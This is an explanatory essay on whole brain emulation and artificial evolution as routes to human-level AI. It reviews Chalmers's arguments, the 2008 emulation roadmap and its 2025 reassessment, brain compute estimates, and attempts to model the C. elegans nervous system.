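# Building Human-Level Intelligence by Emulating the Brain or Repeating Evolution

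## The two proposals and the arguments that they can succeed

Whole brain emulation and artificial evolution are two proposed ways of building a machine as intelligent as a human. Emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail, then writing software that behaves as that brain would have. Artificial evolution imitates the process that produced brains, putting a population of programs through variation and selection until intelligent ones appear. Much of the appeal of both proposals is that neither requires a theory of intelligence beforehand.

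### Neurons, genomes and the cost of computing

The brain works mainly through neurons, cells that specialise in passing signals. A neuron's voltage rises or falls in response to signals from other neurons. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels along its fibre and affects further neurons at contacts called synapses. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes those strengths. Most neuroscientists think this is how brains learn. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the number of neurons at about 100,000 in a fruit fly's brain and just under 100 billion in a human's.

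A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. To make one, researchers usually fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace every fibre from slice to slice. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that electron microscopy picks up very little of the molecular detail, such as receptor types and ion channels, that sets how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires. To turn the map into a working model, researchers have to measure those quantities some other way or guess them.

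A brain simulation, in the broad sense, is any computer model of brain activity, including one with invented wiring. An emulation must match both a particular brain's behavior and the internal process that produces it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took the word from computing, where an emulator reproduces the low-level operations of one machine on another. In their strict definition, a brain has a state x(t), a rule f that turns the present state and the inputs I into the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a readout g that turns states into outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain, in this narrower sense, if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its update rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

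Taken literally, that definition would probably rule out any copy of a real brain. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, which means that tiny initial differences between two copies grow until the copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the copy's errors should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copy would then do something the original might equally well have done.

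Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would contain the memory trace itself, or report that there was none.

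The evolutionary proposal imitates the way genomes change over generations. A genome is the complete set of DNA that an organism inherits. It guides the growth of a brain, which then learns, but it does not list the brain's synapses. Copying errors alter genomes, and alterations that help their carriers leave more offspring tend to spread. An evolutionary algorithm applies the same process to candidate programs. It makes a batch of candidates, scores each one using a rule called the fitness function, discards the low scorers, copies the rest with random changes, and repeats. For a program that steers a simulated walking robot, the score might be the distance covered before the robot falls over. A fitness function for intelligence is harder to write and takes much more computation to run because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, a candidate may have to develop, learn and think before it can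 be scored.

Computing requirements of this kind are measured in two units with similar names. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total amount of computation is measured in FLOP. FLOPS means operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give about 1,000 FLOPS for a very simple model of one neuron and 1.2 million for an electrically realistic one. A computer would therefore need 100 trillion FLOPS to run the simple model of 100 billion neurons as fast as a living brain. Simulating a year of that brain's activity would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, however fast the computer runs.

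### Turing's child machine and Moravec's birds

Turing (1950), in the paper that introduced the Turing test, turned to evolution because writing a human-level program by hand would take too much labour. He guessed that a program able to pass as human in conversation would take up to a billion binary digits, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty programmers would need fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". His alternative was to write a program for a child's mind and educate it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. Turing likened this procedure to evolution, with the child machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material,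 changes in the machine to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

Turing expected the experimenter to work faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent judge can do it sooner. The experimenter can also trace a weakness to its cause and think of a change that would fix it, whereas natural selection depends on a lucky mutation. People still give both reasons, but both make the process less like evolution, since the more the experimenter designs, the less is left to variation and selection. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he called his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

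A quarter of a century later, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, used evolution as evidence that the problem is tractable. Intelligence evolved independently in vertebrates and in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, and birds reached mental abilities like those of mammals using different parts of the brain. He describes a film in which an octopus puzzles at length over a lobster in a corked fishbowl, then grips the bowl, pulls the cork and eats. He argued that if evolution could produce such animals without a plan, engineers should be able to build intelligence too, just as they achieved flight after birds, bats and insects had shown it was possible. Early aircraft struggled because their engines were too weak, and he estimated that the computers of 1976 were likewise a million times weaker than an intelligent nervous system.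 He thought electronics could close the gap in a decade.

John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, replied with a page of objections, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He thought the field was short of ideas rather than computing power. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computing power, and he suspected that existing computers could do it if programmed well enough. He added that engineers can use some designs that evolution cannot reach. The flight analogy supports him, since birds proved that heavy things can fly but were a poor guide to building aircraft, which do not flap their wings.

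### The argument from emulation

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned both ideas into numbered premises, so that a sceptic would have to name the one that is false. By "AI" he means, here, an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. The emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
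3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries, which allows much more time than most enthusiasts do. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

Chalmers argues from biology that the brain is a machine, since every organ, including the brain, appears to be a system of law-governed parts. He argues that it can be emulated because microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes, and a close enough simulation of any machine's microphysics emulates the machine. He adds that science keeps getting better at modelling living things. The step from emulation to AI is nearly true by definition, since an emulation reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour and a system that behaves like a human counts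 as AI.

Premise 2 is the most doubtful, and the point about microphysics supports it less than it seems to. Sandberg and Bostrom start from a similar idea, that a computer can compute whatever a physical system computes, but immediately warn that this does not show the computation is feasible. Nobody proposes to simulate a brain particle by particle. Proponents hope that a coarser level of detail, perhaps neurons and synapses with a few chemical properties, is enough for the copy to work. Whether it is enough is an empirical question, which Zanichelli and colleagues still listed as open in 2025.

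Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, reports that the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, in a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, denied that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, even in principle. Plotnitsky also suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, relied on his argument's long deadline. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 people will simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed another century for whatever else inside neurons matters, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He rightly called these seat-of-the-pants estimates, and they give people alive today little reason to expect to see a brain emulated.

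Other objections predate the argument. In 1961 J. R. Lucas argued that no machine that works as a formal system can equal a human mind. He relied on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, and he thought a human mathematician could see that the statement is true. Roger Penrose made a related argument and claimed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Hubert Dreyfus denied that people think by applying explicit rules to symbols, as the AI programs of his day did.

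Chalmers believes that all of these objections fail, but he replies that even if they succeed, his conclusion concerns artificial systems, which need not be conventional computers. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system, so if it uses special quantum processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. Dreyfus can allow that the brain works by processes below the level of symbols, for example in networks of simple units that resemble neurons, and engineers can build such networks as well.

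This reply answers Dreyfus without requiring a new kind of computer, since ordinary computers already run artificial neural networks. But if Penrose is right, software on a standard computer could not do what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom's project would then fail, though Chalmers's conclusion about AI would survive. Anyone defending brain emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense therefore has to dispute Penrose's claim about the brain.

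John Searle and Ned Block dispute the last step, arguing that a machine could behave just as a person does and still have no mind. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room, answering Chinese messages by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. The answers look fluent, but the person doesn't understand them. Some critics suggested that the program should simulate the neurons of a Chinese speaker instead. Searle replied, in a passage quoted on a lecture slide in the University of St Andrews' *Objections and Responses*, that such a program copies only the "formal structure" of the neurons' firing and misses the brain's power to produce mental states. Block imagined a machine with an enormous table of sensible replies for every possible conversation up to some length.

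Block's machine matches outputs by looking them up, so in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it is a simulation and not an emulation. It is a better objection to judging minds by their outputs than to copying brains. Searle's response does apply directly to emulation. Chalmers sets both objections aside by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. Machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

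That seems the right choice for a question about what machines will be able to do, and Searle could accept the conclusion without changing his position. It doesn't address whether the emulation would be conscious, which would matter most to a person who hopes to live on as a software copy. Chalmers argues separately that a system that duplicates the brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would also have a mind, but the emulation argument does not depend on this claim.

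In the symposium, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn raised further worries about the roles of the body and of culture, respectively, in intelligence. Chalmers answers that an emulation can include a simulated body and social surroundings, though this takes more computing. He is more open to the idea that something non-physical helps to run the brain, since he is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. But he sees little evidence for a non-physical influence on behaviour that nobody could emulate, though he does not entirely rule one out.

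### The argument from evolution

The evolutionary argument in Chalmers is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did so, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Premise 2 rests on Turing's idea that we should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did, because we have some foresight and evolution had none. A sceptic might answer that evolution had supernatural help, enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. Chalmers included the words about mechanism and miracles so that anyone who appeals to divine help or extraordinary luck has to deny premise 1, which is harder to defend. A sceptic can still object to premise 2 on the grounds that the history is too complex.

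Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments within that premise. The first is that blind search produced intelligence, so the problem cannot be terribly hard, and engineers will therefore solve it by some method. This argument needs a separate reason to think that engineers are good at solving problems that evolution could solve, and evolution cannot supply that reason. Someone with enough confidence in engineers would not need to mention evolution at all. The second argument is that evolutionary algorithms, run on fast enough computers, will repeat what natural selection achieved. It replaces confidence in engineers with the amount of computing needed to match the relevant part of our evolutionary past, which one can at least try to estimate. Both arguments also assume that intelligence was not a freak result of evolution, which is hard to check because every observer, on any planet, will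 find that intelligence evolved there.

In his reply, Chalmers conceded much of this. He would still be surprised if the evolution of intelligence depended on complexity that people could not replicate within centuries. But he gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" and relied mainly on emulation, reasoning that one sound argument for human-level AI is enough.

Even a sound argument that these routes can succeed would not show that either will reach human-level intelligence first. Chalmers also listed direct programming, which he doubted, and machine learning, in which a system starts simple and improves through exposure to data or an environment. Machine learning led to today's most capable AI systems.

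### Possible, affordable, and beyond the human level

Chalmers's premises combine questions that have separate answers. One is whether each route is possible in principle, which depends for emulation on whether the brain is a mechanism that an artificial system can reproduce, and for evolution on whether selection can find intelligence without absurd luck. His arguments are strongest on this question, and stronger for emulation than for evolution.

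Either route could be possible within centuries and still cost more than anyone will pay. The cost depends on measurement, labour and computing, and philosophical arguments do little to settle it. For emulation, it includes tracing the brain's wiring, finding the properties of neurons and synapses that the wiring map leaves out, and running the model. For artificial evolution, most of the cost is the computing needed to evaluate the fitness function, over however many candidates and generations the search takes.

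Chalmers doubts that brain emulation is an extendible method, meaning a way of making intelligence that one can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. A perfect copy of a human brain has human intelligence, so making emulations more exact would not take them beyond that level. He thinks artificial evolution probably is extendible, because people can improve the algorithm and run it for longer. His further argument that human-level AI leads to superintelligence, machine intelligence far beyond that of the most capable humans, requires an extendible method at some point. Faster hardware alone would not make a method extendible, because he does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence.

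## The 2008 plan for emulating a human brain and its 2025 reassessment

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a workshop where specialists in neuroscience, microscopy and computing discussed what it would take to emulate a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom drew on the workshop for their 2008 roadmap, which divides the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the images and running the resulting model. The model also needs a body and an environment. The builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, rather than a theory of how the whole brain works.

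### From a dead brain to a running model

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom planned to cut the brain into slices 50 nanometres thick and scan them with electron microscopes at a resolution of 5 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest fibres. In their tentative schedule, a thousand cutting machines, each ten times faster than the best then available, would slice a human brain in three and a half years. If only a tenth of the tissue needed full resolution, a thousand microscopes with a thousand electron beams each could image it in just under four years. No such microscope existed, but they thought one could be built within a decade.

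Software would then have to line up the slices, trace every fibre and find the synapses. In 2008 people did most of this by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A cubic millimetre contains a billion of those, so one person working without sleep would need more than 100,000 years to trace it. Sandberg and Bostrom expected image-recognition programs to take over the tracing. They were more worried about working out what the parts do, and called the general problem of estimating a model's settings from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue". It helps that synapses that excite the next neuron often look different from synapses that inhibit it. But many synapses are "silent", meaning they lack a receptor they need to pass on a signal. These look just like working synapses under an electron microscope, so a scan would need an additional chemical method to tell them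 apart.

The model has to keep changing its synapses as it runs, or it would resemble a badly confused patient who cannot form new memories. It also needs sensation, since people deprived of it show mental deficits within days. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a detailed body would take about 100 trillion FLOPS and a convincing world several hundred trillion, which is little compared with simulating the brain itself. The spinal cord also learns, so an emulated brain attached to a generic cord might spend months relearning how to move. Scanning the person's own cord would avoid this with little extra work, as it has only about one neuron for every 10,000 in the brain.

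The 2008 plan was to start with worms, snails or insects and work up through mice and larger mammals to humans. One proposed test is to train an animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation responds as trained. A generic model of the species would fail this test, however lifelike it was otherwise.

### How much detail a copy needs

An emulation can leave out fine detail only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behavior can be predicted without tracking the small-scale detail. For example, one can predict what a computer program will do from its logic, without following the electrons in the chip. In a turbulent fluid, however, small swirls keep altering the large ones, so the detail can't be ignored. If brains are like turbulent fluids at every scale, emulation is infeasible.

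Nobody knew in 2008 how much detail an emulation would need, so *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* laid out eleven levels, from programs that only imitate the brain's high-level functions down to quantum interactions. It gave rough requirements for running a human brain in real time at most of these levels. The dates below show when $1 million would buy enough processing power, based on an optimistic and a cautious extrapolation of computing prices.

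| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOPS | Optimistic and cautious dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008, 2023 |
| Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019, 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033, 2068 |
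| Metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044, 2087 |
| Proteome | The above, plus proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048, 2093 |
| Single molecules | The position and velocity of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111, 2201 |

The spiking-network figure looks ten times too low. It is based on 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per update and a thousand updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second.

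Each level also requires different measurements. A population model needs only the average connections between groups of cells, so it loses most of what distinguishes one person's brain from another's. A spiking network needs the full wiring diagram and the strength of every synapse. An electrophysiological model also requires knowing which ion channels each neuron has and where they are. At still finer levels of detail, higher image resolution hardly helps, and the scan has to identify molecules.

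In an informal poll, most people at the workshop put the necessary level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome. The computing power needed varies by a factor of about a million across that range. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation are also more likely than most neuroscientists to think a manageable level of detail is enough.

### From one neuron to 86 billion

Sandberg and Bostrom took their estimates of the computation needed to simulate a single neuron from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. The integrate-and-fire model needs the least. In its common "leaky" form, the neuron sums its inputs, loses charge over time, and fires and resets at a threshold. This takes about 5 operations per simulated millisecond, or 5,000 FLOPS, more than the 1,000 that Shulman and Bostrom allow for a very simple neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from 1952, calculates how ion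 channels open and close as the voltage changes, generates the spike from that activity, and takes 1.2 million FLOPS.

Both figures are for models that represent each neuron as a single point. Real neurons have long branches, and the voltage at the tip of a branch can differ from the voltage in the cell body. Some branches seem to do calculations of their own. A multi-compartment model therefore divides each neuron into thousands of short pieces and solves the equations for each piece, which multiplies the computation required by another 1,000 to 10,000.

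A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. At 1,000 FLOPS each, they need about 9 × 10¹³ FLOPS. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons bring the total to about 10¹⁷, and multi-compartment ones to between 10²⁰ and 10²¹. (An appendix to the roadmap gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for nearly the same multi-compartment calculation, apparently because it counts 1,200 operations per millisecond as 1,200 per second.)

The totals for point neurons leave out synapses, which number in the thousands per neuron. This is why the spiking network in the table needs so much more computing power than 86 billion simple neurons.

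### Matching the brain's abilities without copying it

A machine that can do whatever a brain can do might need much less computing power than a copy of a brain. Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate how much would be enough in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to forecast when advanced AI might arrive. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

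The approach he trusted most starts from the brain's mechanisms. The simplest version is to count the spikes that arrive at synapses each second and assign some amount of computation to each spike. Ralph Merkle did this in 1989, assuming 10¹⁵ synapses and ten spikes a second at each, and got 10¹⁶ operations per second. That is a thousandth of the corrected spiking-network figure, mostly because Merkle counts only the spikes that arrive, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom update every connection a thousand times a second whether or not a spike has arrived.

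Another approach estimates the brain's computation by scaling up from a part of the nervous system whose job computers can already do. Hans Moravec estimated that the retina performs a billion calculations per second and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this approach less weight, since the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He also calculated an upper limit from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 2 × 10²² bits a second.

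Carlsmith compares the exercise to planning a bridge by studying an old one. You may learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not the minimum needed. His 10¹⁵ is likewise an estimate of what would suffice, and more efficient software might need less.

An emulation must reproduce the brain's internal process, and a copy of a particular person must also reproduce that person's memories and quirks. Carlsmith requires only that a machine produce the right outputs, by any process, as well as a generic human brain would. Such a machine can omit any biological detail that doesn't contribute to performance, if its builders know which details those are.

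They also have to get the software from somewhere. Carlsmith assumes that the right program exists and warns that creating it may be very hard. An emulator would take its program from the brain scan. If copying a brain requires multi-compartment neuron models, it would take 100,000 to a million times as much compute as his central estimate. Much of that gap can be seen as a result of not knowing which details matter, and it mostly disappears if simple point neurons are enough.

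### What the field could do by 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues kept the 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation and added a checklist. According to the summary on their website, a "minimal brain emulation" must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of its synapses, represent different types of cell, use at least point neurons and run at the timescale of spikes. The threshold for counting a model as whole-brain is 90% of the neurons in the written report and 95% on the website.

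A model that meets every requirement is only a candidate emulation, and it could still behave nothing like the animal. How closely it matches the animal is measured separately. Requiring point neurons is also modest, since they belong to the coarsest level of detail that most of the 2008 workshop's participants thought might work. Even so, when Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten dimensions, none did well on all of them.

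The 2025 reassessment divides the work into recording brain activity, mapping the wiring and modelling. Recording was not one of the three main capabilities in 2008, when researchers hoped to infer what each neuron does mostly from a scan of a dead brain. It is now included because they have made so little progress on that inference.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data neuroscientists can record at once, counting both the number of neurons and the sampling rate, grew about a hundredfold after 2008. Electrodes went from recording a few hundred neurons at a time to several thousand. Calcium imaging, which uses molecules that glow as a neuron becomes active, reached about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but it usually takes 1 to 30 readings a second, too few to separate the spikes of a busy neuron. Voltage imaging can separate them in tens of thousands of neurons,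 though only for short periods.

Nobody had recorded activity across any animal's whole brain at single-neuron resolution. The closest attempts covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the roundworm. These recordings lasted minutes or hours, often with the animal's head clamped in place, so they missed most of its behavior.

Mapping progressed faster. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 for the first roundworm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Complete maps still exist only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly.

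A single graphics processor can now run a simulation the size of an insect's nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation would need about 10¹⁹ FLOPS and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The computing figure is shaky, because elsewhere they put a mouse neuron at 0.3 to 4 million FLOPS, and at that rate 86 billion neurons would need 30 to 400 times less. Either way, they find that large simulations now run short of memory, or of capacity to move data between processors, before they run short of computing power.

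A more basic problem is the shortage of data for the models. Researchers rarely have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same individual, and when they do, the map usually lacks the molecular information that would show how strong each synapse is. Recording more activity does not fully solve this, because different combinations of settings can produce the same activity. Sandberg and Bostrom had already cited experiments in which quite different sets of ion channels gave a model neuron the same firing pattern. To find the right settings, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching chosen neurons on or off with light and watching how the others respond.

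Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record a whole mammalian brain this way in the foreseeable future. They propose collecting everything, including wiring, molecules, activity and responses to interference, in worms, flies and zebrafish. From these data, they hope to learn rules that predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, then apply them to mammals, where only structure can be mapped completely. This seems the most sensible plan available, but a rule that works in a fly may not work in a mouse, and fly data can't show whether it does.

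### Which expectations held

The actual price of computing in 2020 was between the two forecasts. Carlsmith gives about 10¹⁴ FLOPS for a $10,000 graphics processor that year, so $1 million would have bought about 10¹⁶, counting only the chips. For the same money, the cautious forecast was 10¹⁵ by 2023, and the optimistic one was 10¹⁸ by 2019. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological detail is enough. That conclusion depends on the optimistic forecast, because under the cautious one even a billion-dollar project would have to wait until about 2049.

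*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* was right about the scanning method. Nearly all synapse-level maps made by 2025 came from electron microscopes, including some with multiple beams. Its estimate of the raw image data for a human brain, about a billion terabytes, is also close to the 2025 estimates of 1 to 2.8 billion. It correctly identified inferring function from structure as the hardest problem. That problem was still unsolved in 2025, as was the question of which level of detail is enough.

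Sandberg and Bostrom were less successful in predicting what would hold the work back. They expected that, if the research went well, the limits would be computing power and money for large scanning facilities. Money for scanning still matters for mammals, but the models are limited more by a lack of measurements than by computing power.

That affects how much warning the world would get. Sandberg and Bostrom reasoned that if computing were the last obstacle, emulations of increasingly complex animals would appear one after another, giving people time to prepare for human ones. If instead the last obstacle is knowing how to turn a scan into a working model, computers will already be fast enough when somebody works that out, and the step from simple animals to humans could be short. The 2025 findings make this second scenario more likely than it looked in 2008, although the slow and expensive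 mapping of large brains would still delay it.

Sandberg and Bostrom also saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately, and they were right that the computers of 2008 were powerful enough for one. By 2025, models of the roundworm and the fruit fly could reproduce particular behaviours, but Zanichelli and colleagues still listed a validated emulation of either animal as a goal for the field.

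## The roundworm: a complete wiring map without a working copy

The nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long, should be simple enough to emulate if any animal's is. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and researchers can identify the same ones in every worm. The worm uses them to crawl, reverse, search for food, sleep, and learn to avoid smells it has encountered alongside something harmful.

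John White and colleagues published the roundworm's wiring map in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the work, so they traced the neurons through printed micrographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and 600 gap junctions, which join two neurons electrically. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that this map is a composite of five animals, including a larva and a male. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, it also had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's underside. Later teams have mapped about ten individual worms' brains and two whole animals.

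### What OpenWorm built

Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*, by a worm-simulation researcher, describes the field's early history. Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös modelled the worm's crawling in 1991, and two more ambitious projects in the late 1990s never got far. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head. The team had the wiring but not the electrical properties of the neurons and their connections, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. Many later models have filled in the missing values in much the same way.

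OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, started in 2011. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) described its aim in *OpenWorm* as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. By 2018 the project's two main programs, c302 and Sibernetic, were working together. c302 turns the wiring map into equations for the voltages of neurons and muscles, and its neuron models range in detail from integrate-and-fire to multi-compartment. Sibernetic simulates the body and the fluid or gel around it, and contracts the muscles according to c302's output.

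The simulated worm could move, but its movement is poor evidence that the wiring produces crawling. In a later *OpenWorm* paper, Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain that the modellers set the neurons' voltage dynamics by hand, and the software then calculated the muscle activity and movement. Signals passed only from neurons to body, so nothing the body touched could affect the neurons. Laboratories had made electrical recordings for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to base the rest on similar channels in other species. Sarma and colleagues called the level of detail "inadequate for biological research". The project then had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries but no central funding, and a task could wait months for a volunteer with the right skills.

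David Dalrymple, then at MIT, started a project called Nemaload to collect the missing data. The plan was to disturb living worms' neurons thousands of times using optogenetics, which switches neurons on or off with light. In 2011 Dalrymple predicted being "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but abandoned the project in 2012.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome often doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. Researchers can guess from the genes that the two neurons express, but the guess may be wrong. For example, the worm neuron AFD can inhibit its neighbour AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also sends another chemical signal. Many mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters.

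The strength of a connection is also uncertain. Modellers usually estimate it from the number or size of the synapses, but some synapses hardly work. The map also doesn't show timing or the neurons' electrical properties. The missing electrical properties are a particular problem in the worm, because most of its neurons are thought not to spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and they pass on graded signals. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which doesn't affect its neighbours until its voltage crosses a threshold, is therefore a poor model of most of them.

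Neurons also signal outside synapses by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with a matching receptor. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like signalling molecules, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. Some of these signals act within seconds and others over hours. They can also change which synapses matter. In a small group of neurons that controls the crab's stomach, such chemicals determine which of several possible circuits the same wiring forms.

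Finally, a wiring map is fixed, but learning keeps changing the strength of synapses and how readily neurons respond. Wiring also varies between individuals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to 40 or 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, although mostly the same neurons touch each other in every worm. Nobody knows how much these differences matter.

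### Stimulating the neurons one at a time

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of how well the wiring predicts function. The Princeton team bred worms whose neurons carried a light-sensitive protein, to activate them, and a calcium indicator, to record their activity. They held each worm still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron with a pulse of light lasting up to half a second and watched the other neurons in the head for a response.

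They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons across 113 worms, covering 66% of the possible pairs in the head. They classed 1,310 pairs, or 6%, as functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, by whatever route the signal took. The remaining 94% include some connected pairs, because the statistical test was strict and the results for many pairs were inconclusive. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory.

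Pairs of neurons with a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than pairs without one, and the chance fell as the route through the wiring got longer. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs showed no functional connection.

Signals can travel through several neurons, so Randi and colleagues built a computer model of the network to compare their measurements with the wiring. They took the strength of each connection from the wiring map and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression, then stimulated the model's neurons one by one. The model's R², a standard measure of fit that equals 1 for perfect predictions, was below 0, which means its predictions were worse than assuming the average response for every pair of neurons.

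They then chose the connection signs and strengths that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections that the map lacked. The fit improved but was still poor. Next they tested 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides and certain other chemicals normally. The wiring predicted these worms' responses somewhat better, though still badly, which suggests that signals outside the synapses account for part of the mismatch.

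The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants their responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants. They consider this a minimum, because the search would miss pairs that also signal through synapses.

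They also recorded unstimulated worms and tried to predict which neurons would be active together. A simulation built from the measured responses did better than the wiring-based model. Its lead was greatest when the team drove only the six neurons that gave the best match, but it also did better when they drove all the neurons, according to the 2022 preprint by Randi and colleagues.

Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment. The genetic changes left the worms crawling at a fifth of normal speed or less, so their neurons may not signal normally. Responses also varied between trials, sometimes in sign. The wiring-based model rests on assumptions about timing and how neurons respond to their inputs, and errors in them would make the wiring look less informative than it is. The RID result doesn't depend on that model, though, because the map itself shows that the routes out of RID are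 weak and indirect.

### Models since 2024

Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, went further than OpenWorm by closing the loop between brain and body, so that what the body encounters affects the neurons. Their model, BAAIWorm, has 136 multi-compartment neurons with 14 types of ion channel, attached to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as a real one does.

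BAAIWorm uses the worm's real connections, but Zhao and colleagues chose their strengths and signs by optimisation to make the neurons' activity resemble recordings. They checked single-neuron models against electrical recordings for five neurons and assigned values to the others by functional group. The mean squared error in the correlations between neurons is 0.076, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even a closer match would be weak evidence for the model, because the network was tuned to produce it and other settings might have matched equally well. The model also omits more than half of the worm's neurons and all neuropeptides. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, describes the behaviour of both OpenWorm and BAAIWorm as "limited and often inaccurate".

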